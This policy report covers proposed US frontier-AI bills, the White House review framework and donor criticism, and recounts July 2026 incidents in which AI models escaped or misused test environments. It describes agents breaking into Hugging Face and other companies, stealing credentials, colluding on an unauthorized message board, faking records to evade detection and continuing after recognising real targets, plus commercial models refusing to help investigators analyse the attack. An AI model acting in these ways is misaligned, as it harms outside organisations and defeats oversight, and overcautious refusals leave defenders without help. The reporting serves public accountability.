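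The verifier decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. If the verifier later learns something that invalidates an earlier favorable finding, it must report again within seven days. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

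A very large developer can receive a bad report and keep selling its model. The bill fines companies that refuse to hire a verifier, deny it access or mislead the department, but not companies that reject a verifier's advice. The department's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they could be stricter than the bill. If a verifier concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend the model.

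Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Injured people or their families could sue only for willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might make verifiers careless, but it might also be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, since a single incident could cost far more than an auditing firm is worth. The bill would discipline verifiers through their licenses instead. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This would give verifiers a reason to report every doubt, which could be expensive for the companies they assess.

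It is unclear who would do this work. The duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the department has licensed one that can take on clients. The sponsors were evidently unsure about the supply, because they also ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry.

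### The power to suspend a model

The June draft contained no emergency power over AI models. Eight days after its release, the Commerce Department used an export control order to force Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, includes a procedure for emergencies.

The secretary of commerce could restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would first issue a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The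 secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

After that, the secretary can issue a final order, with written findings, that lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding each time that the danger still exists. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs.

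Companies would have most reason to worry about the first stage. No court may review a provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A secretary who misjudged the danger could keep a company's main product off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. That would be a serious loss for a company that earns most of its revenue from one model. But the secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and must send every order to Congress within three days.

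The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an order that ignored the procedure. Whether this would have protected Anthropic in June depends on the reason for the export order. If officials had justified it by the risk of an imminent catastrophe, they would have had to follow the bill's procedure. If they had cited only China's access to American technology, they could still have used the export laws.

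### Penalties and state law

Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. California's SB 53 has the same maximum per violation but does not count each day separately. A company that operates without a current disclosure statement pays $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years, the only prison term in the bill.

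The FRONTIER Act would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but it would displace them permanently. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, or incident reporting. Those obligations are the core of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, their child protection laws and control over their own purchases. California's law on training data would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk.

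States would lose the right to set their own standards, but their attorneys general could opt in to enforcement. Those who did would receive the incident and audit reports and could sue for the federal fines themselves, even when federal officials did not act.

Two omissions would matter to supporters of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, though the protections in California and Illinois would probably remain because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas the bill would preempt. The bill also does not delay preemption, so states would apparently lose the power to enforce their framework requirements on the day it became law, up to a year before the federal requirement took effect.

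### Warner's Secure AI Development Act

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced S. 5061 on 21 July. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign.

His bill would make the voluntary review in Trump's June order compulsory, a contrast King & Spalding draws in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A company would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. It would also have to list the model in a public registry at NIST. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could test the model against their own systems before its release.

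The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of officials and outside experts would work out how to measure that performance. Because the bill has no threshold for computing power or revenue, a small company could have the same duties as Google. The advantage is that the law would still apply if dangerous models became cheap to train, which is where the FRONTIER Act is weakest.

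Bannon and his allies had asked in May for dangerous models to require government approval, and Warner's bill does not go that far. After its tests, the NSA gives the company "voluntary security guidance". A company that fails to give the NSA access faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day, with no upper limit. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company seven days to withdraw the model from the market and hand it over.

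The clause on fines counts the days on which a company's model is available without the NSA's guidance, but the company cannot control when the NSA sends it. Read literally, a company that missed the deadline and did not withdraw its model within the seven days could keep accumulating fines while it waited for the agency to finish. A committee would probably want to rewrite the clause.

Under the bill, companies, researchers and others could voluntarily report incidents to NIST for a public database.

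### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill would require the largest companies to have a kill switch. In April, Trump had told Fox Business that "there should be" safeguards such as a kill switch for some AI agents.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This could include a company that builds its products on another company's model. A developer that only publishes its model weights for download would apparently have no duties, and it could not switch off copies on other people's computers.

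The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and any case where a system hides its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

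After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to shutting the system down. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not delay the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

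Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had escaped its test environment and broken into another company's systems. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered that escape, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Lau and colleagues describe the escape as taking place during an evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Lieu could argue that the exclusion ends when the system gets out. The bill should have made this clear, since the escape was one of two incidents he gave as reasons for it.

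The act also leaves state safety laws in place, which may help explain why Steinhauser supported it after opposing the June draft because of preemption.

### Where the bills stood on 7 August

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Secure AI Development Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published or introduced | 4 June, as a draft | 23 July | 21 July | 23 July |
| Sponsors | Three Republicans, three Democrats | The same six | Warner (Democrat) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) |
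| Who has the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in 36 months | Any provider of a model with dangerous capabilities | At least $500 million a year from covered AI systems |
| Incident reports due | 15 days | 72 hours | Voluntary | 15 days |
| Emergency order to stop a model | No | Yes, by Commerce | No | Yes, by Homeland Security |
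| Fines per day | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million; $10 million for defying an emergency order | At least $100,000 | Up to $2 million; $20 million for defying an order |

None of these proposals was close to becoming law when Punchbowl published the interview. The Great American AI Act was still a draft. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Warner's bill was with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026). It had no Republican sponsor, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had championed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that Congress needed to get the Kill Switch Act "across the finish line this year", according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs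 to be passed this year* (2026).

The simplest reason for the lack of progress is that even the oldest bill had existed for only 17 days, and most bills wait far longer for a hearing, if they get one. But the June draft had already drawn the objections that would hold up a broader law. Many Democrats and safety groups did not want to give up state laws in exchange for the federal duties it offered, while the White House and part of the industry thought those duties too strict. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption of state laws but made it permanent, and it strengthened several of the duties, so it was unlikely to satisfy either side completely. Subramanyam, who sponsored it, called it "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed a bill that could pass and get the president's signature.

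Congress had little record of regulating AI. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It targets people who post intimate images of others without their consent, including AI-generated images, and the websites that host them.

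## The OpenAI and Anthropic security incidents of July 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its systems by an unknown party. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Lieu and Houchin cited the models' escape when they introduced their bills. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three other organizations. In every case, the models were being tested on their hacking ability.

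### Why companies have their models hack

In a security evaluation, a developer gives a model a hacking problem and records how far it gets. Anthropic often uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into another machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. The results help a company decide what safeguards a model needs before customers can use it.

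Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. They also tell the model to attack. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, so the test environment normally has no internet connection.

### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent reached some internal datasets and several company credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know which model the agent ran on.

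Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack records with commercial American models, but the models' guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Forlini (2026) identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The Commerce Department had restricted Fable in June because its guardrails seemed too weak.

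### OpenAI identifies its own models

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models had been working on ExploitGym in an environment without direct internet access, and escaped through a software flaw unknown to OpenAI. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

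OpenAI's statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally was accurate but flattering. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August, dates the alert to 19 July, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on 20 July.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions by the agent between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that appeared to contain material from ExploitGym and a related test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, pointed out that the agent only simulated the results of the destructive commands it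 issued to the company's cloud systems. He concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things".

The next day Reuters reported that the agent had also used systems at Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing power. Fortune (2026) overstated this as a breach of a second technology company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios that a customer had left its own program open to anyone on the internet (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). The agent had used that program as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, and Modal's platform was unharmed. Hugging Face corrected its timeline to make this clear. OpenAI added on 28 July that its models had entered four accounts on four outside services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It did not name the services.

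### Anthropic checks its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, six ended with a model inside a real organization's systems. Four of the six involved the same organization. The earliest dated from April.

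Anthropic's models ran in a test environment supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out to get online. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. When they came across real companies, they mostly assumed the companies were part of the exercise.

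The three models behaved differently once they had evidence to the contrary:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm.
- Mythos 5 reasoned at first that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
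- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, realized later that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their training to behave as intended). The instructions excuse much of the behavior, since a person told that every target is fake might also attack a real one, but they do not excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after it had identified its target as real. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had added two faults in the models to the explanation: they explained away inconvenient evidence, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

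Anthropic also emphasized that it had found its cases through its own review, whereas Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agent in the act. But Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time the April intrusion had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The July search also missed a set of records containing a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment.

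On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the actions did not result from an escape or a misconfiguration.

### The harm, and what OpenAI did not disclose

The documented harm consists of stolen credentials, private data that the models read or copied, and the work of investigating and repairing the systems. Neither company reported any physical injury. In OpenAI's August account, the damage at Hugging Face looked worse than it had in July. OpenAI's agents had gained high-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and GPT-5.6 Sol had copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents had also taken control of a research cluster at OpenAI,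 although OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

People outside the company had been asking for such details since July. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who runs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, wanted to know more about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted 13 points for OpenAI to explore, including whether its models had colluded. OpenAI promised a technical report and allowed an investigation by Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

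METR found that about 1,200 of the agents had colluded, trading more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from transferring private data. OpenAI also admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the hacking tests resumed.

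On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, they raised the company's failure to notice the attack as it happened and the guardrails that can keep defenders from using AI. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a group of House members who requested the underlying logs on 10 August, his office announced in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026).

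OpenAI did not release the logs. In a second letter to the company, Casar (2026) complained that METR and Redwood had received only six days of supervised access and could examine nothing after 13 July. He listed questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what had happened to the stolen credentials, and whether it had told any government agency. Anthropic did not release its logs either, and did not say how often models used inside the company had exceeded their limits, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic had said in July that it was withholding most transcripts to protect the organizations its models had entered.

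### The employees' petition and the watchdogs' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the signers. More than 1,300 people had signed by 4 August, according to *STATEMENT* (2026) from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, in which he endorsed the petition and called for mandatory rules.

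The petition's signers wanted the means of a joint slowdown to exist before anyone needed it. They argued that society might one day need to buy time, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's involvement makes the petition weak evidence of a staff revolt. A company that may have to slow down also has an interest in its competitors having to do the same.

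On 31 July a watchdog coalition of more than 50 organizations and experts, by the count in MLex's *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026), asked Congress to investigate at once, with hearings and testimony from OpenAI. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, blames the attack on OpenAI's own decisions about the model, the test and the safeguards. The groups argued that voluntary commitments cannot force a company to take part or hold it accountable when it fails. They also asked Congress to let states adopt stronger protections, which the FRONTIER Act would partly prevent.

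Many of the signers were progressive groups, and FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* doubted that a Republican Congress would investigate on their advice. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic lead sponsor, called for hearings and for passage of the bill, writing, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." Obernolte, its Republican lead sponsor, cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to give CAISI more resources.

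### Do the incidents support mandatory rules?

Supporters of binding rules can argue that a law could have required monitoring during hacking tests like these. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models and flag dangerous plans, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also conceded that checking the internet connection beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped.

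Pre-release reviews, such as the one in Warner's bill, would have done less. CAISI had tested GPT-5.6, but the model that caused most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The FRONTIER Act's duties also apply to models that a company uses only internally.

It is also unclear whether a reporting deadline would have helped. OpenAI told the public one day after it connected its models to the attack. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after finding its cases and told the public three days later. Both companies took much longer to notice what their models had done. Still, under the FRONTIER Act, the internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May might have counted as a loss of control, and having to report it to the government could have made managers take it seriously six weeks before the attack. California's rule on models that deceive their developers,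 which was already in force, might also have required a report, since Casar's letter mentions agents that faked records to avoid detection.

Opponents of new rules can reply that the damage was modest and fell far below the bills' thresholds for a catastrophe. Both companies disclosed what they found and tightened their controls without a new law, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly old lessons from the attack, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and keeping track of credentials. Companies already have reasons to do these things, and a detailed statute could soon become outdated. American rules also would not bind developers abroad, and OpenAI expects freely available models to reach similar abilities soon.

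Schneier asked why the government was not prosecuting OpenAI under the existing Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. A prosecutor would have difficulty with that comparison because the act mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face. Victims could still sue for negligence, but only after the damage is done and only if they find out about it, which the organizations in Anthropic's cases had not.

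The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that disclosures by two companies within nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry, though they show that the risk is real. Other developers may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked for them. Anthropic urged other developers to search their records as it had, but no federal law required them to.

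## The White House response and the criticism of its ties to the tech industry

The White House took no public action against OpenAI after the company acknowledged on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, an official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By 6 August, Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters were attributing this restraint to his ties to the industry.

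### "We're looking at controls"

In the Oval Office on 29 July, a reporter for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked Trump about controls on AI. "We're looking at controls," he replied, according to the reporter's article, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). He said that the United States led China "by a lot", that China had "virtually no controls", and that he did not want restrictions that would put the United States in second place. He added, "I know many of these people," and said he did not want to restrict them "from doing great work here". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in the room.

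China does have controls on AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and put them through a security assessment, mainly to police political content. Trump may have meant that China does little to slow the development of powerful models, which is a more defensible claim.

In the Fox Business report *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, Sinkewicz (2026) took Trump's answer to mean that stricter rules were under consideration. But Trump named no specific control, and he may have been talking about the voluntary review he had ordered in June, which was due three days later.

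OpenAI's Sam Altman was in Washington the same day to brief officials on the company's next model. Semafor reported that he would see Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* also reports a planned meeting with Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the hack with senators "a little bit". He had also come to Washington in June to argue against requiring companies to get government approval before they release a model, and to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

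Reporters asked Altman when OpenAI would release the new model, and he replied, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about." No law required OpenAI to discuss a release date with anyone. Altman said the government should be able to test models that reach new levels of capability, but he would not commit to mandatory vetting.

### The meeting of 4 August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework for the voluntary review had been completed by its 1 August deadline. The official would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump's June order justifies part of this secrecy, because it classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and lets officials share the threshold for a covered model only "as appropriate". But it does not classify the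 framework itself, which is supposed to cover how the government will protect companies' secrets during a review and which "trusted partners" will get early access to a model. The official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day, staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies met administration officials at the White House. Gioino's (2026) headline, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, suggests that the president took part, but Axios' source described a staff-level meeting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft in July, yet Semafor reported that even they had not seen the details beforehand. The White House called the framework complete, but Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation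 framework* that the companies had come to review the current draft, so it is unclear how finished it was.

The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Her account, based on anonymous sources and other outlets' reports, is the fullest description of its terms:

- The review covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. One source said that officials had clearly defined neither condition.
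- Developers who take part submit a model in a form as close as possible to the one they plan to launch.
- Officials from several agencies run the review together.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access to it. The developer's own employees would have limited access during that time.

The last term is the most relevant to the July incidents because it relates to how companies use unreleased models internally. But it would apply only to models that a company was about to launch, which excludes the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Meta, which attended the meeting, disclosed that week that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a test.

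Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the review. That would exempt the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although a voluntary American review would probably not have covered them anyway. Some American developers of open models feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Smaller companies complained that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private.

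People with opposing views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the decision to keep it private "baffling". Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic lead sponsor, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI in public view.

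### Five senators object to case-by-case rules

On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Wiles, Bessent, Lutnick and Kratsios. The signers were Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Chris Coons of Delaware, Mark Kelly of Arizona, Adam Schiff of California and Mark Warner of Virginia. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, has the letter's full text.

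The senators cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the government not to be "passive", but they spent more of the letter on what the government had already done, above all the June order that led Anthropic to shut down two models within hours. They argued that even a justified intervention does harm if nobody can predict it, because developers may delay releases and customers may avoid building American models into important work. They added that the executive branch must keep Congress informed when it uses powers Congress has delegated to it, such as export controls.

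They also warned that uncertainty would push customers toward Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that the share price of one Chinese lab had roughly doubled after Anthropic's shutdown, and that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack. Neither fact shows that many customers switched. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, told Gioino that companies chose Chinese AI mainly for its price and the freedom to adapt open models. He agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" made things worse.

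In the letter, the senators asked nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They asked which standards and legal powers the administration relied on to restrict a model, which officials made the decision, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. In one question, they asked what law allowed officials to informally ask a developer to make changes under the threat of an export control, and whether the government kept records of this.

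In the longer term, they wanted a statute, but they did not endorse a particular bill. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would have met more of their demands than Warner's own bill, which has no such procedure.

### What the critics alleged

Two days after the senators' letter, Reuters reported the opposite complaint, that the administration was doing too little. Rozen and Alper (2026), in *Trump’s tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans and Democrats*, quoted two conservatives and two Democrats who linked the administration's response to the industry's influence.

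Steve Bannon complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" in both the White House and the national security agencies. He wanted "at least a rudimentary framework of some sort of regulatory apparatus", and acknowledged that this was an odd request from an opponent of the administrative state. The request was vaguer than the demand he and his allies had made in May that dangerous models require government approval.

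Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House". Reuters quotes no proposal from her, and in the remarks it printed, neither she nor Bannon blamed Trump personally. A supporter who blames Trump's staff and the companies can attack the policy and remain loyal to him.

Democrats blamed Trump. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon said that Trump had been absent because he believed the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. This is an accusation of political alliance and does not depend on any particular payment. Wyden also objected to Republican efforts to block state AI laws and to remove the limits that companies such as Anthropic place on the use of their models.

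Representative Greg Casar of Texas made the most direct accusation about money, writing in a social media post that Trump "took millions from AI billionaires" and was now "too busy cashing in" to protect jobs or national security. He also dismissed the voluntary review as something "no one has seen". He did not call for a specific law in the post, but four days later he led the House members who asked OpenAI for its logs.

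The White House and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters, nor did the donors and former officials it contacted. Anthropic declined to comment.

### The donations

Tech companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., according to Reuters. MAGA Inc. is a super PAC, a political committee that can accept unlimited donations from individuals and companies but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with their campaigns. Donations to the PAC do not go to Trump personally, so they do not support Casar's phrase "cashing in" if he meant it literally.

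The table shows the largest gifts connected to AI, including those to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Efforts to elect Trump | More than $250 million | 2024 campaign |
| Elon Musk | MAGA Inc. | At least $5 million | 2025 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | September 2025 |
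| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Fall 2025 |
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | MAGA Inc. | $12 million | Since January 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Reported April 2026 |
| Asha Jadeja, a Google investor | MAGA Inc. | At least $5 million | 2025 |
| Stephen Schwarzman, head of Blackstone, which invests in AI infrastructure | MAGA Inc. | At least $5 million | 2025 |

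Most of these figures come from Rozen and Alper, who used Federal Election Commission (FEC) records. The Brockmans split their gift to MAGA Inc. equally, and the month they gave it comes from The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*. The two rows on Leading the Future rely on NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

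MAGA Inc.'s FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), confirms a quarter of the $12 million Andreessen Horowitz total. Andreessen gave $500,000 on 3 February 2025 and $2.5 million on 31 March. The filing also shows $1 million from the chipmaker AMD in January 2025.

Musk's 2024 spending accounts for most of the $300 million. He owns an AI company, but he also had large interests in cars, rockets and government contracts, and in August 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill that much of the industry opposed. His spending is therefore poor evidence that donors bought a hands-off policy on AI. Donations from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz are better evidence, because their fortunes depend more directly on how the government treats AI companies.

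The AI industry was also only one of MAGA Inc.'s sources of money. The committee raised $176.9 million in the first half of 2025 and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), $102 million in the second. The Brockmans gave about 9 percent of the year's total. The MAGA Inc. gifts in the table total at least $52 million, roughly a fifth of what the committee raised that year, though some of the Andreessen Horowitz money may have arrived in 2026.

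The parent company of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com gave MAGA Inc. $30 million, more than any other donor, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The center found that 96 percent of the committee's money came from donors of at least $1 million, many of whom stood to gain from Trump's policies.

MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows $312.3 million in the bank at the end of February 2026. Trump cannot run for another term, and the money was mainly meant to help Republicans keep control of Congress in November. A Republican who wanted to vote for AI rules against Trump's wishes would have to consider who would get that help.

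### Jobs and access

Reuters names four people from the tech industry whom Trump brought into his administration. Musk oversaw cuts to the federal workforce in the first months of the term. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House AI czar and argued for a hands-off policy. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Kratsios from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

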